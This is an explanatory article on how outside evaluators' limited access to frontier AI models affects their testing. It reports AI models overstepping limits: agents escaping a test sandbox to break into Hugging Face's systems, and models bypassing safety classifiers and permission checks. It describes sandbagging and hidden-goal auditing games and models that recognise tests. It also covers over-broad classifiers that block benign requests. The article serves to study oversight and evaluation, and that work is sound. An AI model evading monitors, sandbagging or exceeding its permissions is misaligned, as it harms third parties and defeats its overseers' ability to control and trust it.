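# The access gap between frontier AI developers and outsiders, and the external evaluation of their models

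## What developers can use and see that outsiders cannot

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their staff can use versions, settings and records of a model that nobody outside can. This access gap most affects external evaluators, the people and organizations outside a developer who test its models or review its safety practices, because what they can find out depends on what the developer lets them use.

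### One model, four people

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, but its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards block requests that look dangerous. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

By that morning, Anthropic staff could have been working with the model for weeks. The company's engineers had already used it for software migrations they describe as otherwise infeasible, and it had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Staff on certain teams can also load versions saved earlier in training, run a version with its refusals removed, examine the model's internal activity, and read logs of its work for other employees. Anthropic's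 *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, describes company teams doing each of these things.

The nonprofit METR, which examined Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, had less access than Anthropic but got it before the public did. It worked through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model and get text back, and Anthropic also gave it some internal information. Its observations are dated 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic to publish.

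A university researcher can use Fable 5.2 from release day for $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the work is in biomedicine or computer security, the researcher's institution can apply for access to Mythos. But the researcher has to rely on the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, for anything about the inside of the model.

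Three days later, cheema (2026) discussed that document's figures on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema wanted to know how far this changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but found almost nothing in the document on either question. Anthropic's staff could go back to the model and measure the effect, but a researcher with the public API cannot repeat the analysis because the API does not expose the internal activity it depends on.

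Ordinary users get Fable 5.2 with the safeguards on, and even a harmless request may trigger them. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on the previous version, Fable 5.1, would continue to block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution.

### The five parts of the gap

These four people differ in how early they can use a model, how few safeguards it has, how deep their technical access is, how much surrounding information they have, and how freely they can speak about what they have seen. An outsider can have a lot of one of these advantages and hardly any of another.

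Developers' staff use a new model before outsiders can. They can also return to its checkpoints, the versions saved during training, which Anthropic calls "snapshots". Outsiders occasionally get access to internal models too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they had internally at the time.

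Safeguards make a model's underlying ability harder to measure, because a tester who gets a refusal to a question about viruses doesn't learn whether the model could have answered. Refusals lowered the scores in Anthropic's own biology testing of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused. Outsiders who want to measure underlying ability also need a version with reduced safeguards, and only the developer can supply one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

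Technical access ranges from black-box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, through grey-box, which adds some internals or settings, to white-box, which includes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the activity inside the model. Testers without white-box access can still benefit from the raw chain of thought, the full text of a model's working before its answer, which most users see in summary or not at all. All four companies gave METR this text for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Most outsiders have only black-box access, and even that is not always stable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists complaints from practice: very low limits on the number of requests, updates during a test that spoil earlier results, and providers that quietly swap in a weaker model when their servers are overloaded. Testers often have no good way to check whether the model has changed.

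Developers also have information about the model that outsiders lack, such as the training data, the logs and what staff say to one another about it. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods when it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Information of this kind can matter more to an evaluator than time with the model. For its review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, but it ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. This was a sensible way to use ten days, but it meant that much of the evidence behind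 METR's outside opinion came from the company under review.

How freely outside evaluators can publish what they learn varies between projects, even when the same two organisations are involved. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined its August risk report, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later and studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw far more internal material for this study and could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Ordinary users can post any conversation they have with the model, but they have little to reveal.

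### From training to release

Most of these differences arise from how companies build a model. The 5.1 system card is a fair guide to the newer model too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newer model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes this text only as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. In post-training, the company turns the raw model into an assistant and shapes how it behaves, including what it refuses. Staff save checkpoints during training and test several of them to track how abilities rise before they judge the finished model. The helpful-only version exists alongside these checkpoints.

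A developer can deploy a model internally well before the public hears of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the review that precedes internal deployment and on how the company monitors internal use. Outsiders see only a summary of the evidence this monitoring produces. For example, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The model's card gives outsiders this rate and a description of the behavior, while Anthropic's staff have the transcripts.

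External evaluators usually get involved around this stage. Anthropic gives them a version of the model trained against harmful answers, a version without that training, or both, and says it considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

Some safeguards are separate from a model's weights. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so the differences between them must come from the systems around the model, chiefly classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A company can quickly switch off classifiers for a trusted tester. But the refusals a model learns in post-training are part of its weights, so to provide a version that never learned to refuse, the company has to make and store a different set of weights.

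The company publishes the system card on release day. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, on a separate schedule. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July. The whole process can be quick. The 5.1 models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and were on sale on 1 September.

Developers do not release every model to the public. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Most outsiders could not use the model, but they could read about it in the system card Anthropic still published.

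### The main external evaluators

Several organisations recur in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donation-funded nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests whether a model might deceive the people overseeing it or pursue aims of its own. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining what AI systems do and why.

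The other two belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes starting joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

Some of these organisations now also place staff inside the companies for weeks or months, as embedded evaluators.

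### Why companies withhold, and why outsiders object

One of the four main reasons companies give for restricting access is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can run it without the company's safeguards, and every account given to an outsider is another way for a thief to break in. Evaluators also have to secure what they are given, and in February 2026 METR published an outline of how it protects confidential access and information.

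Anthropic says it split its model in two because of the risk of misuse. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic reports that testers deliberately left internet access on in the UK AISI tests of Mythos 5, and that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

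Trade secrets come up most often when an evaluator wants to publish. Anthropic told METR that it aimed its redactions at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the secret is a training method, even a careful description of the evidence may help a competitor.

The last reason is that outside testing occupies a company's own engineers and can take weeks. Anthropic has said that it had to provide significant scientific and engineering support for an early collaboration with METR. UK AISI estimates that its lightest round of tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that its deepest takes several weeks.

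Outsiders object that the companies grade their own models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the 5.1 models in-house, set the thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and decides whether a model has crossed them. Mowshowitz thinks most of those decisions have been good, but he complains that outsiders cannot tell what higher score on biology would have triggered the next threshold. He also thinks Anthropic reached the wrong answer on the automation of AI research. UK AISI considers independent testers valuable partly because they have no stake in the result, which removes both real and suspected conflicts of interest, but it thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

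Outsiders also do not control how closely they can examine a model. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the companies that have given evaluators access before release did so voluntarily, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as still dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to a black-box API.

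## Models that staff use before the public, or instead of it

Internal deployment lets a developer's staff use a model before the public can. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The company may later release the model or keep it to itself permanently. By the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had models that they did not intend to sell.

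### From first use to first news

Staff often start using a model before its training is over. Anthropic gave employees several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during the late stages of training, and more employees adopted the model over time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised 2026) quotes this from the model's system card and reports signs that staff also used Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release.

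Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, but its staff had been able to use it since 24 February. Early signs in training had pointed to a very strong model, and the company worried that it might damage internal infrastructure. So for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before putting an early version into wide internal use. The model passed, but a day is a short time to look for rare behaviour, and Anthropic writes that it found some problems in its safety processes after using the model internally.

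Much of what staff do with these models is software work and AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2, "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps). By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from AI agents for every human workday, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI figures relayed in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026).

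Employees may also use a model with fewer restrictions than customers face. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often use helpful-only versions for research, and that an internal system might be able to run code on company servers or change live systems. A public chatbot can't do either, and customers' requests pass through an interface that limits and logs them.

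The public sometimes learns of a model only when it goes on sale, but can also learn of one in other ways, such as from a risk report. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, a month after the date the report covers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic's February report covered no model stronger than Opus 4.6, as METR noted in its review, although staff received Mythos Preview that month.

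Employees also talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Congress has had less success getting information. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

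Outsiders can rarely date the start of internal use exactly. For most models, they can only tell that it began by the day an outside tester got access or the day a report covers. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects some of the testers' dates.

| Model | In use or testing by | Release or announcement | Interval | How the earlier date is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
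| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | at least 4 weeks | METR received access that day, according to miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, for partners only | 6 weeks | Anthropic gives the day staff received it |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026, with no release planned | at least 4 weeks | Anthropic's risk report covers that date |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | almost 7 weeks or more | METR dated its observations |

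Only the row for Mythos Preview directly measures how long staff had a model before outsiders did. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. These few dates give no sign that the wait is getting longer, though a six-week lead is a bigger advantage when models improve faster.

### Who gets a restricted model

A company can widen access in steps, starting with its staff, then governments, selected organisations, vetted professionals and finally everyone. It can also skip steps or stop at any of them.

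Governments sometimes test a model early, and they can influence when others get it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI talked with officials about misuse for weeks before it widely released its mid-2026 models. It also reports that the US government considered limiting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, but decided not to after the company added guardrails. Anthropic did, however, apologize on its launch post for a disruption to access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive. This seems to conflict with the Claims Journal account, and the archive page is the weaker source.

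Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software infrastructure use the model solely for cybersecurity. Government organisations and other outside groups also received it for testing. Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic notes that its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. The group of users later grew from a few partners to several hundred infrastructure-focused organisations around the world, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version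 of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

About two months after the partners, the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class without the abilities that had worried Anthropic. When its classifiers react to a topic in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, users of the apps get an answer from an older model instead, while API users get a refusal by default. Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It also planned a trusted access programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biology abilities. By September it had relaxed the public version's restrictions slightly, allowing Fable 5.1 users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

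OpenAI gave selected organisations a head start of only days with GPT-6 Astra, whereas the Glasswing partners had months. It had slowed the release because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Astra then became its first model to reach that threshold, which means it might find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to the strongest cyber abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos and said the purpose was to let businesses address vulnerabilities first.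 Because the head start was so short, most of the protection rests on the limits OpenAI places on what ordinary customers can do with Astra.

Even a general release may leave out whole countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all.

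### Why a model can be dangerous before release

In January 2025, most developers' safety policies focused on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a test just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. By then, someone may have stolen the weights, employees may have secretly misused the model, or AI agents may have pursued goals that nobody gave them, possibly even during training. The paper compares pre-release testing with crash-testing cars, which makes sense if the danger comes from customers using the product, but a powerful model can also harm people who never use it. METR also objected that a company working in secret exposes the public to these risks without their knowledge or consent. It still wanted testing before release, but it also asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before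 wide internal use, monitor that use and disclose how they manage the risks.

Three months later Stix and colleagues looked at what could happen once models do a large share of a company's own research. One scenario involves a scheming model, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If staff unknowingly set such a model to work on its successors, it could gather resources and shape those later models. In the other scenario, research speeds up so much inside one company that the company accumulates power without the government or public noticing. Both scenarios were largely speculative, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use.

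METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months.

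In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills. Agents stuck on very hard tasks found ways onto the internet, shared discoveries through unauthorised channels, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use only. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

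This is close to what METR had warned about. OpenAI had not planned to release the research model, so a policy that began with testing before release might never have applied to it. The public also learned of it late. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 21 July the company said its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) at first called the main model a "pre-release model", and explained a week later that it had never intended to release it.

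OpenAI's later experiments suggest that much of the danger lay in how it ran the models. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. With Astra, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers' tool use.

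The incident supports only part of METR's case, because nobody stole a model and no employee misused one. It also happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, which METR wanted companies to run earlier. Earlier testing can therefore cause harm itself unless the company contains and monitors it properly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or shut off would be a much harder problem. That fits METR's judgement from the spring. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had missed problems too, and discovered three cases of its models hacking real websites only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past test runs.

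### Protecting the public or keeping a lead

Developers reply that holding a model back protects people. If attackers and defenders get a powerful hacking tool on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to find the flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes. Mowshowitz accepts this argument for Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos* he contrasts it with GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 as a general precaution and that turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos Preview was specific, since anyone with a credit card could have used it to find undiscovered flaws in nearly all the world's software if it had been released.

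The head start is temporary, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident soon. This makes early access more valuable to the defenders who have it, but doesn't help the rest. Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity when the models broke in, and it began reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models. OpenAI added it to the programme afterwards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Delangue has an interest in this view, because his business is built on sharing models, but the programme had plainly missed an organisation that needed it.

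The argument from defence is even weaker for a model that only staff can use. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing, which is a reason of convenience. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may also be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might speed up competitors. Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers.

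That result supports the main objection to internal-only models, which is that they concentrate ability in the firms that already have the most. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company uses its best model to build a better one and has less and less reason to share either. In a post quoted by Liberty, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that it raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had reason to promote Astra in its launch week, but he was also admitting that customers and competitors had been working with something worse.

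Safeguards can also widen this gap. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added classifiers to block help with frontier AI development, including work on training pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic said it feared that other developers would build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic uses Claude to help develop the next Claude, so it was denying the public help with a kind of work it does itself. A few developers also accumulate knowledge, including mathematical results from models that no outsider can run.

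Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) goes further and proposes barring a company from building a successor with any model that the public has not had access to for at least 90 days. Patel argues that wide use would help developers improve alignment. But the rule would have required Anthropic either to release Mythos Preview despite the danger or to keep it out of research on successors. A version with strong safeguards, such as Fable 5, might satisfy the rule, but the public would be using a much more restricted system than the company's researchers use.

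## What deeper access lets an evaluator find

Early outside evaluators of frontier models could do little more than send text and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little for a serious audit, and the later debate about access grew out of that paper. A model accepts so many inputs that a tester can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. This kind of black-box testing therefore tends to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes how the model behaves. Testers also can't tell whether a reply reflects the model itself or the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

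White-box access makes the search more efficient. Gradients show how a small change to an input would affect the output, so an attack algorithm can work towards a harmful answer instead of trying one prompt after another. Evaluators can also study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether it has an ability it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues added a category called "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which lets evaluators trace a problem to a developer's decision.

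When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better argument for black-box testing, which it treats as the minimum for any audit because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice. That is a good reason not to accept documents in place of access to the model, but it doesn't justify limiting an audit to outputs.

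### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a scale of three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. The levels combine what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. The paper matches them to the EU's standards for "appropriate" access.

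| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Prompting and red teaming, with and without safeguards |
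| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, classifier responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods behind the company's tests | At least 20 business days | More precise estimates, training that draws out hidden abilities, targeted attacks on safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the classifiers themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Reading and altering internal activity, gradient-based attacks, checking what the model learned from |

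Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a paying customer gets. The raw chain of thought, for example, can show whether a wrong answer was accidental or deliberate.

With the token probabilities in AL2, an evaluator needs far fewer samples. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one partly by chance. If it answers a question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator who estimates that rate from 100 samples will typically be off by four or five percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 30% directly, at least if the answer is a single token. The advantage is greatest for rare behaviour. An answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts will probably not appear in 1,000 samples, but the evaluator can still read its probability. This works less well for agents, because their success depends on thousands of tokens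 and on whatever their tools return.

Evaluators can also test for ability by fine-tuning the model. If its score rises sharply after training on a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already, since so few examples can't teach a difficult skill.

At AL3, evaluators can look for signs of deception or suspicion inside the model. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as the difference between honest and dishonest statements. Evaluators can also strengthen or suppress such a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. Details of the training data help them predict which dangerous subjects the model may know about and choose where to test.

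In practice, outsiders often got less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 were also well short of 20. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they had only public information. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

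Charnock and colleagues sorted the methods by reading the literature and consulting experts. They did not measure how much more an evaluator finds at each level of access, and readers need that measurement to judge how far to trust an evaluation that finds no problems.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an evaluator estimates before testing that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and suppose the test never gives a false positive. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability. A test that detects half of them would flag ten and pass the other ten along with the 80 harmless models, so 10 of the 90 models that pass, or 11%, would be dangerous. A test that detects 90% of them would pass only two dangerous models among 82, or 2.4%. In general, if the prior probability is *p* and the test detects a fraction *s* of the models with the ability, the chance that a model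 that passes still has it is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

Both evaluators could report "we found no sign of the ability", yet the remaining risk would be more than four times higher in one case than in the other. Readers can't tell which case applies unless they know what access the evaluator had, which is why Casper and colleagues wanted audits to disclose their level of access.

If the better test also flagged three in ten harmless models, it would flag 24 harmless models along with the 18 dangerous ones, so most of its alarms would be false. A clean result would still be reassuring, because only two of the 58 models it didn't flag (3.4%) would be dangerous. But a company could reasonably doubt an alarm, especially if acting on it meant delaying a release.

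These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of a real frontier model's flaws a test catches, because nobody has a full list of those flaws. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it.

### Finding a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score instead of doing what the developers intended. Three of the four teams of human auditors uncovered it. Four attempts are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

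In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into something a person can understand. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning, and an outsider would need something like AL3 to use either. But Anthropic had developed its agents on this game, so the result may be unrepresentative.

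A different Anthropic agent found seven of ten planted behaviours just by holding hundreds of probing conversations with its targets. Conversation alone can therefore uncover a lot when the behaviour is visible in a model's replies, although a person then had to review the many worrying transcripts the agent produced.

### Finding a hidden ability

Sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could, is harder to notice, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at UK AISI in which the auditors got more access halfway through.

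A red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let it prove that they still had the ability. One of these, Cedar, imitated a model about a ninth of its size on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. The remaining three were harmless, but the red team tried to make them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, one occasionally switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly.

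The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They had the weights and could use probes, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They were right to suspect Oak, but they also suspected all three harmless models. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not harmless.

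The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution to a task and see how far its score on that kind of task rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one harmless model. But it wrongly dropped its suspicion of Oak too, because it had run out of time to train any model on hacking tasks. It finished with two correct judgements out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single example would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 percentage points.

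| Method | Access needed | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts | Black-box | Missed | Weak suspicion | Many false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Black-box | Missed | Flagged after an 8-point rise | Many false alarms |
| Probes for deception | White-box | Strong signal on many tasks | No useful signal | Some false alarms, including from double negatives |
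| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Fine-tuning | Detected | Detectable, but not tried in time | Some scores also rose by about 10 points |
| Training on a different task | Fine-tuning | Detected | Missed | Some scores also rose |

The black-box methods failed on Cedar because its mistakes were the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The auditors read its transcripts and found nothing odd. Prompting failed because apparently random prompts also raised the harmless models' scores, so a rise proved little.

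The fine-tuning result is more encouraging than the final score. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had been holding back. An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do may therefore not have to prove that it was sandbagging. Fine-tuning requires AL2 access, so the most useful extra access in this game was not the deepest kind. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, UK AISI's summary of the game, adds that the promising methods need more access than external evaluators often get.

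The rules somewhat favoured the deeper methods, because the red team could train its models to fool black-box monitoring but not white-box detectors. It may also be easier to elicit hidden abilities from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags for its own reasons. But a real sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform, and an evaluator could catch it by reading its chain of thought. The game had only one blue team and ten models, counting an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate a catch rate for the calculation above. It does show that a capable team with several weeks of combined working time can confidently clear a model that is sandbagging.

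### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing can also miss failures that are rare per use but numerous across millions of users, even after a very long run of good behaviour. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. In ten million uses, there could still be up to 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 30 million clean trials.

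This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it does in real use. If it recognised half the trials as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 500 would count, and the limit would double to 60,000 failures. If it recognised all of them, the evaluator would learn nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Models now recognise tests fairly often, but the measured rate depends on the tool. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. In that analysis, the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its internal activity found unspoken suspicion in 6.5%. Another tool, which describes internal activity in words, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed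 most of these cases.

Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes from a stricter measure, which counts only the audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a real choice. A judge scores the internal evidence in each transcript from 1 to 10, and only scores of 6 or more count. cheema gives shares of 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures aren't comparable with those for Mythos Preview, but they suggest that the problem is growing. In June 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

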